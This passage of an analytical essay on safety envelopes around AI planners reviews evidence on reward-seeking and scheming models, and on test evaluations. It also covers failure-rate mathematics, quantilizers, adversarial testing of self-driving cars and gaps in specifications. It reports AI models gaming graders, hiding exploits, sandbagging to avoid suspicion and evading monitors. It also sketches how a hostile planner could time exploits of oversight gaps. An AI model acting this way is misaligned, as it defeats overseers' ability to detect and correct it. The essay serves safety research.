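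A planner hides something, in the sense that matters for scheming, only if it adapts its behaviour to what its overseers can see. An optimizing planner can fool people without doing this, by exploiting a limit of their eyesight. In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the judges, but the system had no model of them. It had learned a position that won their approval, and would presumably have kept to it if the camera had moved.

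These cases show that optimizing planners arise in ordinary research, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, and nobody counted the projects without such cases.

### A model that behaves well only under test

Some AI models might behave well only when they believe someone is testing them. Such a model is not indifferent, because its behaviour depends on a gap in its supervision. Whether it is optimizing or scheming depends on why it behaves this way.

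*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which do what they believe their grader (the automated process that scores their work) rewards, even when users or developers want something else. It distinguishes two forms. A terminal reward-seeker seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental one seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both behave the same way while a grader is present.

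The difference matters for an envelope. A terminal reward-seeker would use a gap whenever that raised its score, which makes it an optimizing planner. An instrumental reward-seeker might leave a gap alone for months and save it for when it mattered, which would be scheming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a similar distinction and argues that reward-seekers and related AIs are both more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against. They are easier to defend against partly because copies of a reward-seeker generally have no common goal, since each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. But Redwood Research expects vastly superhuman versions to pose an enormous risk.

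To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed. They used snapshots from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers avoided putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test.

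Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. These are the rates at which they broke it:

| Snapshot | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

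The grader's influence thus grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. A test with harmless coding-style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, showed the same trend. Across 14 sets of tasks, later snapshots on average sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

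Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research had trained two openly available models on coding tasks in which they learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problems. After this training, the grader's average influence on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking grows because working out what the grader rewards works in many different environments, whereas most tricks work in only one. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate even if it starts out rare. The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the snapshots had none of the safety training that released models get. It is good evidence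 that training can turn a planner into an optimizing one, but it doesn't show how common this is in the models people use.

Released models do sometimes search for gaps, and unlike the StarCraft agents they can do it within a single task. Højmark and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Mythos Preview adapted to what its overseers might notice, which is scheming within one task, but it isn't evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

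### Tests for scheming

Researchers test for scheming more systematically by building situations in which a model could gain something by deceiving them. Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, worked with OpenAI on a large set of them in 2025. They counted covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". They found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

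Across 26 tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13 per cent of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7 per cent. Training against one type of covert action reduced these rates to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. But o3 also remarked more often that it was being tested, in 4.5 per cent of cases instead of 2.3, and this probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Apollo Research's later results for OpenAI's models have been fairly reassuring. Its *Scheming research* page records low rates of covert deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In July, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Apollo's results for other companies' models were less conclusive. Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before, and Apollo declined to give a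 formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as better aligned than Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when run without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

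The system card also describes what Astra can do when told to evade OpenAI's monitors. The model underperformed on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Its written reasoning was also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. These results concern ability rather than inclination, but they mean a scheming version of the model would be harder to catch.

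Anthropic's assessments are mixed as well. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. By September, in the card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

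### Do staged tests exaggerate?

Many of these tests give a model a goal, put an obstacle in its way and make deception an easy way round it. Critics object that such tests produce the behaviour they are meant to detect. Apollo says that its 2024 experiments found scheming when researchers "strongly nudged" models to pursue a goal. Dharna and colleagues left most staged demonstrations out of their collection, and the one they included illustrates the problem. In 2023, news reports said that GPT-4 had hired a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and had claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and done the clicking, and the model had come up with only the lie on its own.

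The objection is a good reason not to read 13 per cent as the rate at which o3 deceived its ordinary users. But tests can also give rates that are too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with users over the grader because they expected graders to reward this. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that the errors do not average out, and that researchers find them only by reading what the model did in each run.

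Astra mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being tested, even though it puts less of its reasoning into words. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo therefore did not count the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further and says that its author cannot rule out that the model is faking. A cooperative model would score zero on OpenAI's test of staying within its authorised target, as would a scheming model that recognised the test.

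The evidence for optimizing planners is much stronger than the evidence for scheming ones. Optimizing behaviour appears in ordinary training runs and released models, but none of these tests shows that a released model has a lasting hidden goal. Engineers who put an envelope around a current AI agent should therefore expect it to use gaps that raise its score. They cannot yet rely on a good test result to rule out scheming.

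## How failure rates change when the planner chooses the situation

Engineers often express the risk that remains with a safety envelope in place as a rate, such as one failure in a million cycles. That rate depends on how many gaps the envelope has and how often the planner reaches them. A new planner can therefore change the rate by orders of magnitude even if the envelope stays the same.

### Risk over many cycles

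Let ε (epsilon) be the probability that the planner meets a gap in any one cycle. The chance that it gets through $n$ cycles without meeting one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives this formula in a footnote. There, ε is an upper limit on the probability that the world model is wrong at each step. A planner that provably follows the specification in the model then follows it in the real world over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

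If ε is one in a million, an indifferent planner has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million cycles safely. If the checker runs ten times a second, a million cycles takes about 28 hours of driving. To have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding every gap, the car would have to stop after about 10,000 cycles, or 17 minutes.

The limit also has to hold in every cycle, whatever has happened before, so an average rate isn't enough. Suppose a bus drives a fixed route that takes a million cycles, and there is a single gap at one junction. The average rate is one in a million, but the bus meets the gap on every trip.

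For most machines the planner chooses much of the route. Its own rate is

$$\varepsilon_\pi = \sum_{s} d_\pi(s)\, g(s)$$

Here $s$ is a situation, meaning a state of the world together with the action the planner proposes. The function $g(s)$ is 1 if the situation is a gap and 0 otherwise, and $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of its cycles that planner $\pi$ spends in that situation. The envelope and the outside world determine $g$, but the planner strongly influences $d_\pi$.

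Test driving measures $\varepsilon_\pi$ only for the planner that did the driving. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as it is deployed in the same operating domain. (This is a little generous, since 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention.) They add that the estimate could become invalid without any change to the car if human drivers got used to self-driving cars and drove more aggressively around them.

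Changing the planner can greatly change the failure rate, even when both planners are trying to avoid crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the streets at a test facility in Michigan. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the state's real rate of 3.00. When Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, drove in simulated traffic on the same streets, its estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Applying the human drivers' rate to Autoware would therefore have underestimated its crash rate by a factor of about a thousand.

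### A planner that looks for gaps

A planner trying to reach a gap may control only some of the conditions for it. Suppose the checker has the wrong braking rate for wet roads, and that this matters only when the car brakes at the last permitted moment. The roads are wet in one cycle out of 20, and on wet roads an ordinary planner brakes that late in one cycle out of 50,000, so ε = 1/20 × 1/50,000, or one in a million. A hostile planner can't make it rain, but it can brake late whenever it likes. If it does so at a randomly chosen moment, its chance of reaching the gap is one in 20, which is 50,000 times higher than ε. It can also wait until the roads are wet before braking late.

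Other planners can search before they act. Suppose a planner simulates a million plans, drawn independently from ordinary behaviour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing through a gap. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. With three million plans, it is 95 per cent. An indifferent planner also has a 63 per cent chance of meeting a gap in a million cycles, but those cycles take 28 hours of real driving, during which its overseers may notice near misses. The searching planner makes its million attempts in simulation and needs to carry out only one.

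This search works only if the planner's simulator is right about something that the checker's world model gets wrong. Otherwise, both models predict that the harmful plan is harmless. An optimizing planner doesn't need such a simulator if it trains on the real system, because each training run is itself an attempt. The StarCraft agents that learned to leave the area where they could control their units found their gap this way.

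A planner that knows where a gap is and can reach it fails as soon as it chooses to. Neither ε nor the planner's record then predicts when it will fail. A scheming planner can run a billion cycles without a failure while it waits for a better moment, even though that record would normally be strong evidence that ε is below three in a billion.

| Planner | Probability of harm | If ε is one in a million |
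|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, over $n$ cycles | 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ | 63% in a million cycles |
| Controls late braking but not the weather | Probability of a wet road | 5% at a random moment; near certain if it waits for rain |
| Searches $N$ independent plans with an accurate simulator | 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ | 63% with a million plans |
| Knows of a gap that it can reach | 1, when it chooses | 100% |

### Average error and uniform error

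The same problem arises when people choose a planner by its score, which is an estimate of how good the planner's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is. A small error in this estimate can be harmless if it is small for every policy, but disastrous if it is small only on average.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ its score. In this part of the argument, ε is an error in the score and no longer a probability. Suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε, for any policy. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the best score and $\pi^*$ the one that is truly best. Then

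$$\begin{aligned} V(\hat\pi) &\ge \hat V(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \\ &\ge \hat V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \\ &\ge V(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the score of $\hat\pi$ is at most ε too high, the second because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$, and the third because the score of $\pi^*$ is at most ε too low. So the best-scoring policy is at most 2ε worse than $\pi^*$, no matter how many policies there are or how hard the planner searches.

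A small average error does not protect a planner that picks the highest-scoring policy. Suppose that all but one of a million policies have true values between 0 and 1 and are scored exactly right. The other is catastrophic, with a true value of −1,000, but its score is 2. The average error is then about 0.001. Picking a policy at random would carry a one-in-a-million chance of getting the catastrophic one, but picking the highest score guarantees it. If 0.001 had been the largest error instead of the average, the highest-scoring policy would have a true value at most 0.002 below that of the best policy.

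People who work on AI call this effect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to safety specifications, arguing that a proxy for "harm" may match people's judgments well in normal situations but diverge from them under optimization. A specification may therefore have to be highly accurate if the planner is a strong optimizer.

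The 2ε result covers planners that maximise the score, but a scheming planner might not, so an envelope needs a simpler statement. If the checker's estimate of harm is within ε of the truth for every policy, then any policy with an estimated harm of at most $h$ has a true harm of at most $h + \varepsilon$, no matter who chose it or why. The safety theorem holds for hostile planners because it is a uniform guarantee of this kind.

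Engineers get uniform guarantees by working with limits instead of averages. If tests show that a car's brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared on average, a checker that uses this figure will overestimate the braking about half the time. If the engineers can establish that the rate never falls below 7.6, a checker that uses 7.6 is safe on every road, and at 30 metres per second the lower figure adds only three metres to the calculated stopping distance. But they can't establish that limit by testing alone, because there are always situations between the ones they tried.

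A tester has to assume something about how the planner behaves in situations the test doesn't cover. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that a self-driving car that passes one test case will very probably pass similar ones. They place the cases closer together where the situation is more dangerous, and use the assumption and this spacing to calculate how many cases a car must pass for a given level of confidence. The assumption is plausible for a planner whose driving varies smoothly with the situation, but a scheming planner could pass every case and still behave differently in a narrow range of situations between two of them.

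### Quantilizers

Some planners optimise to a limited degree, which puts them between a planner that behaves ordinarily and one that always picks the highest-scoring option. *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works out how much risk this limited optimisation adds. MIRI announced and summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015).

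A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, using the same weights. With $q$ = 1 it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

Because the quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction $q$ of ordinary behaviour, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, then $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

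$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer imitates ordinary behaviour but chooses only from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of plans, which raises expected harm by a factor of at most $1/q$, or 100 for $q$ = 0.01. Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, and the one with the best score goes through a gap in the safety envelope. Someone who imitates ordinary behaviour picks that plan with a probability of one in a million, while a maximizer always picks it. The quantilizer chooses at random from the best 10,000 plans, so its probability is one in 10,000, a hundred times the imitator's. Expected harm rises by the full factor of 100 when all the harmful plans are in the top 1 per cent.

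Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on harm. Ryan Carey discusses the alternatives in *When to Use Quantilization* (2019). One is to maximise the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, but a planner that does this tends to settle on a single action. If that action does great harm that the score misses, nothing limits the loss.

The same limit applies to a search through a fixed number of plans. If someone draws $N$ plans from ordinary behaviour and selects one, its harm cannot exceed the total harm of all $N$, so its expected harm is at most $N$ times that of a single plan drawn the same way. This holds whether the selector wants the best plan or the most harmful one. A hostile planner that may only choose among 100 plans drawn at random from a trusted source can therefore raise expected harm at most a hundredfold. If the planner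 also writes the plans, it can include a harmful one, and the limit no longer applies.

The $1/q$ limit depends on several assumptions, and the most important for an envelope is that the planner actually samples this way. Someone has to build and verify a quantilizer, and quantilization doesn't describe how a scheming planner would behave if left to itself.

The base distribution must also be safe enough that a hundredfold increase in harm would still be acceptable. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 could meet a gap in one cycle out of 10,000 instead of one in a million. Its chance of avoiding every gap would then fall to 37 per cent after 17 minutes instead of 28 hours.

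Repeated decisions can weaken the limit much further, a drawback that MIRI lists. Suppose a certain harm requires three unusual actions in a row, and an ordinary driver takes each of them 1 per cent of the time, so that the harm has a probability of one in a million. If those actions happen to be the top-scoring 1 per cent at each step, a planner that quantilizes each step separately takes all three every time, making the harm a million times more likely. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the hundredfold limit, but the designers then need a distribution over whole plans.

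Finally, the limit applies only to harms. Taylor pointed out that ordinary actions may have large hidden benefits and costs that roughly cancel out, and that a quantilizer might keep the costs and lose the benefits. If both can be unlimited, Carey finds that only pure imitation comes with any guarantee. He left open whether any realistic and important task meets the necessary conditions, and wrote that settling this would mainly take experiments. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in 2024, still describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

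### Tests that search for crashes

Engineers who test self-driving cars have measured how much a deliberate search for failures raises the failure rate. They train an algorithm to control a car's surroundings and find situations that the car handles badly.

In adaptive stress testing, the algorithm receives a large penalty if it fails to produce a crash and a smaller one for each unlikely event, so it searches for the most probable way to crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The algorithm controlled the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Most of the crashes the algorithm found were useless to the engineers because the car was not at fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car.

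Corso and colleagues therefore added the blame rules of RSS, counting a crash only if the car had departed from its proper response for more than a set fraction of the time. The car behaved improperly at some point in every crash they recorded under these rules, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one case, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

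The search algorithm also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures involved a pedestrian moving too close to a car. When the algorithm was rewarded for finding failures unlike its earlier ones, ten of the 25 were of other kinds. In four of these the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too closely.

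These corrections make the search more useful for improving a car, but a hostile planner would not need them. It can use the same gap every time, and a crash that is another driver's fault under the rules might suit it better than one that is the car's fault.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, wanted to estimate how often a car crashes in ordinary traffic without driving it hundreds of millions of miles. They trained a neural network to control the cars around the test car. These cars drive normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Standard reinforcement learning failed because crashes are so rare, so Feng and colleagues discarded the uneventful moments and trained only on the critical ones. In a preliminary experiment, in which the network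 controlled eight cars and simply tried to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network learned to surround the test car with three of the cars and cause a collision.

Aggressive traffic produces too many crashes, so they correct for it with a method called importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a sequence of events $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the aggressive traffic, each crash counts with the weight

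$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the network makes a manoeuvre a thousand times as often as it occurs in ordinary traffic, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted average then equals the crash rate in ordinary traffic, as long as every crash that is possible there is also possible in the test.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million ordinary 400-metre tests. In the aggressive traffic it crashed in one of every 311, about 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed to estimate the ordinary crash rate to a given precision fell by a smaller factor, about 2,100, from 190 million to 91,000. On two physical test tracks, where a real car running Autoware drove among virtual ones, 156 and 117 tests were enough, compared with more than 20 million in ordinary traffic, over 100,000 times as many.

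More recent work shows how much the number of failures found depends on the search method. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two simulated driving controllers, with the same budget for each method. It counted only valid failures, in which the other car had left enough distance for the controller to react. Random actions found the fewest. An evolutionary search over fixed sequences of actions found more, and it also beat an earlier learning method that rewarded valid and invalid crashes equally. A learned adversary that received its bonus only for valid failures found more than either. Varying the starting positions and speeds as well produced 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than that adversary alone. The roughly 200 distinct failures of each controller fell into about 12 patterns.

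The controllers were the same throughout, so the extra failures came entirely from better searching. A test that finds no failures is evidence only about planners that search no better than the test did. A more capable planner may find gaps that the test missed.

The Autoware estimate of three crashes in a thousand miles comes from a successor to Feng's method. At each critical moment, Liu and colleagues make the one vehicle most likely to be involved in a crash more aggressive, while the others drive normally. They also gave Autoware.Universe a separate driving test, and it passed 6 of the 14 sections. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 per cent of cases. It also could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, and its developers fixed these problems after the tests revealed them. Liu and colleagues note that it may not perform as well as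 commercial systems such as Waymo's.

### From faster tests to hostile planners

These speed-ups show that a search with modest resources can raise a failure rate by four orders of magnitude. They don't measure the advantage that a hostile planner has over an indifferent one, which could be larger or smaller.

In the tests, the adversary controls the other cars, while the planner under test tries to avoid a crash. A hostile planner controls the car itself, and no planner is working against it. The test methods also penalise or filter out behaviour that is too implausible, but a hostile planner doesn't have to behave like ordinary traffic. On these counts, it should be better at causing crashes than the adversary in the tests.

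Feng and colleagues also trained their network to make the estimate precise, which requires a good spread of different crashes, rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. When they tried a training method that drove the crash rate much higher, the resulting tests underestimated how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Even in their aggressive traffic, only one test in 311 ended in a crash. A planner that could reach a gap at will would fail every time, another 300-fold increase.

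Other differences work against the hostile planner. A test algorithm can crash a simulated car millions of times and learn from each attempt, while a planner in the real world may get only one attempt before its overseers intervene, and may not know where the gaps are. Simulated crashes can also differ from real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to make simulated ones more realistic. Drivers made an emergency response in 22 per cent of its simulated crashes, compared with 32 per cent of real crashes and 12 per cent of those simulated without the records. A gap that a planner finds in such a simulator might not exist on the road.

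None of these experiments put a formally verified envelope around the car, so they measure how well searches find bad driving, not gaps in a proof. A search can't find gaps that aren't there. Where gaps exist, no single multiplier converts the failure rate with an ordinary planner into the rate with a hostile one. If an ordinary planner meets a certain gap once in a million cycles, a planner that can go straight to it has a millionfold advantage. If engineers make the gap a thousand times rarer in ordinary driving but leave it within reach, the ordinary failure rate falls a thousandfold, while the hostile planner's chance of success stays the same.

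## Harms that the safety rules do not mention

The first premise of the safety theorem is that the specification covers the harm. If it doesn't, better sensors, brakes and checkers won't help, because every part of the envelope already works as designed. The planner can cause harm without tampering with anything, by finding a harmful action that the specification doesn't cover.

### What a car can do without breaking RSS

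RSS limits how a car moves forwards and sideways in relation to other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it so that a car can work out its duties towards each other car separately and then obey the strictest of them. This keeps the calculation simple but leaves out crashes between two other cars. Suppose a planner on a motorway brakes from 108 km/h for no reason, at the 8 metres per second squared that the rules permit. The car behind has kept its distance and stops in time, but a third car was following it too closely and runs into it. The first car has complied with RSS throughout. An ordinary planner would rarely brake like this, but a hostile one could wait until it saw a tailgater two cars back.

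RSS doesn't cover the destination, so a car can obey every rule and still take its passenger to the wrong town. Its distance rules also allow a stopped car to stay in the path of an ambulance.

Robotaxis have repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites at least 55 such reports from San Francisco's emergency services, a figure that later rose to 74. Many cases involve no dangerous driving. A car that can't handle a situation may stop where it is, a typical backup action to avoid a crash, and hold up a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had injured anyone. In March 2026 a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a deadly shooting in Austin (CBS News, *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). The head of the local ambulance service did not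 believe that this had affected any patient.

In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and that failing to respond to them properly is a "functional insufficiency". Koopman and Widen explain that, in the industry's standards, this term covers incomplete specifications as well as technical limitations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA had documented several cases of cars driving straight into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and traffic cones.

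Koopman and Widen propose to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which avoiding crashes is only one. For example, a car might have to leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software estimates a very low risk of collision. Each constraint closes a gap in the safety rules, but they doubt developers can find all the gaps before cars go on the road, because there may be a very large number of very rare hazards.

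### The dispute over what RSS proves

In September 2024 the AI safety researcher David Manheim used RSS to show how formal proof could help with a practical problem. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, suggested surrounding an untrusted driving AI with provably correct code. He wrote that this would keep the AI "in a provably safe box" but would not make it a safe driver. He originally claimed that a car that follows RSS will provably have accidents only when its sensors are wrong, as long as other cars obey the law.

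Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called this a misrepresentation. The road might be more slippery than the car's braking estimate assumes, the software might misread the road layout from accurate sensor data, or an obstruction might force the car off the marked road. Habryka also said that RSS ignored pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the paper does cover them. On a residential street, for example, a car must be able to respond in time to stay at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. Habryka replied that the paper assumes pedestrians follow rules too. He thinks it contains valid proofs about a very simplified world, and that the central difficulty for provably safe AI is getting from such a world to the real one.

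Manheim then changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and events such as lightning strikes.

Habryka was right about the original wording of Manheim's claim, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule out crashes only if every road user keeps to the model's assumptions. The mathematics holds up within the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to prove that cars following one another do not collide. Manheim's corrected claim is about who causes a crash, so it offers little protection from a planner that aims for a crash regardless of who is at fault.

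Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a more general objection. A controller can allow for familiar kinds of uncertainty, such as sensor noise, but in an open world it would also have to recognise things unlike anything in its training. Dietterich believed that no method can guarantee this, and concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed with the general point and changed his title accordingly, but he thought it did not undermine the narrower aim of building cars that don't cause accidents.

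Another commenter listed ten crimes that someone controlling self-driving cars could commit, including blocking roads for extortion, delivering explosives and staging several crashes at once to overwhelm the emergency services. Manheim thought that guarantees could cover blocked roads and diverted cars, but that separate systems should deal with explosives. He argued that demanding a system that can't be used for anything bad leads towards an AI with the power to control everything. Leaving explosives to other systems is a sensible limit on a car's specification, but it means that a safety envelope around a hostile planner depends on those systems.

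### Commands that are safe but defeat the mission

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured how ordinary envelopes handle failures that their specifications don't cover. In their simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before running out of fuel. They inserted faulty commands that need not cause a collision, such as skipping a checkpoint or taking a route that would use too much fuel.

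Over 108 runs, the car completed its mission 44 per cent of the time without an envelope. A Simplex envelope that checked only for driving hazards left the success rate at 44 per cent and detected none of the mission failures. Tsai and Hariri then added the mission's requirements to the specification and had the checker predict whether the car could still meet them. This raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31 to 15 per cent.

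With the longer specification, the checker wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of workable commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. In all 30 runs that still failed, the backup controller stepped in after detection but could not rescue the mission. The inserted faults were also of the same three types as the new rules, whereas a hostile planner could choose a type that the rules do not cover.

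### Nearest unblocked strategies

When an AI causes a harm that its safety rules don't mention, engineers usually add a rule. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that this will keep failing as an AI becomes more capable. If a rule blocks the AI's preferred option, the AI may choose the most similar option that the rule doesn't cover, which may be just as harmful.

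The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise the known drugs, it sets out to invent a new one. After they forbid it to force drugs on anyone, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later it plans to advertise heroin. Each rule works until the AI can think of more options, and eventually it is too capable for the programmers to change it if it resists.

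A milder version of this happened in the early 1980s to the organisers of a naval wargame. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had designed a fleet that swapped its damaged ships for warships held back as fuel tenders. The organisers changed the rules to weaken this trick, but Lenat reported that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new tricks, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

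The argument has three preconditions. The first is that the planner searches for actions by their consequences, so when a rule blocks one way to its goal, it looks for another. Many driving planners do this by scoring possible paths and picking the best, but a planner that only imitates human drivers may not. A general agent that plans towards a goal searches a much wider range of actions, involving all the files, payments and people it can affect.

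The domain must also be too rich for designers to identify everything that resembles the forbidden action. In noughts and crosses, they can check every square and confirm that none works almost like the centre. Avoiding collisions is closer to noughts and crosses than to everyday life, because a driving planner controls little besides steering and speed, and physics largely determines the result. But a car's effects on traffic, emergency crews and passengers are much harder to list, and a general agent's effects are harder still.

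Finally, the designers must lack a complete statement of what they value. Chess is a rich game, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep adding patches. The rule "No two vehicles may touch" is nearly as exact. Nobody has an equally exact definition of considerate driving, or of most tasks that people would give a general agent.

The argument is therefore weak against a rule about collisions. If RSS requires a following distance of 102.75 metres and the planner would otherwise drive closer, the nearest permitted option is to follow at exactly that distance, which is safe under the model's assumptions. The rule's boundary matches where the harm begins, whereas the rule in the drug example still permits harmful options.

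Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that he largely agreed but did not expect anyone to build such a system. He wrote that maximizing a goal while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people would explore other designs. The entry's author answered that Christiano's own preferred design, an agent guided by human approval, would probably also end up searching a rich space for the highest-scoring option. Christiano's advice helps people who are choosing how to build a planner, but anyone who puts an envelope with a list of prohibitions around an optimizing planner has built something close to the design he rejected.

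Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed making the AI learn the purpose behind its patches, the rules its designers add after each mistake. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one and then a red one, its designers could keep adding a rule for each colour. Armstrong wanted the robot to infer from these rules that it should not break vases. He hoped that enough varied patches would teach an AI even very different restrictions, such as not imprisoning children. He left open whether this would work, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. A commenter noted that the method works when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives, as it is with vases, but can fail badly otherwise.

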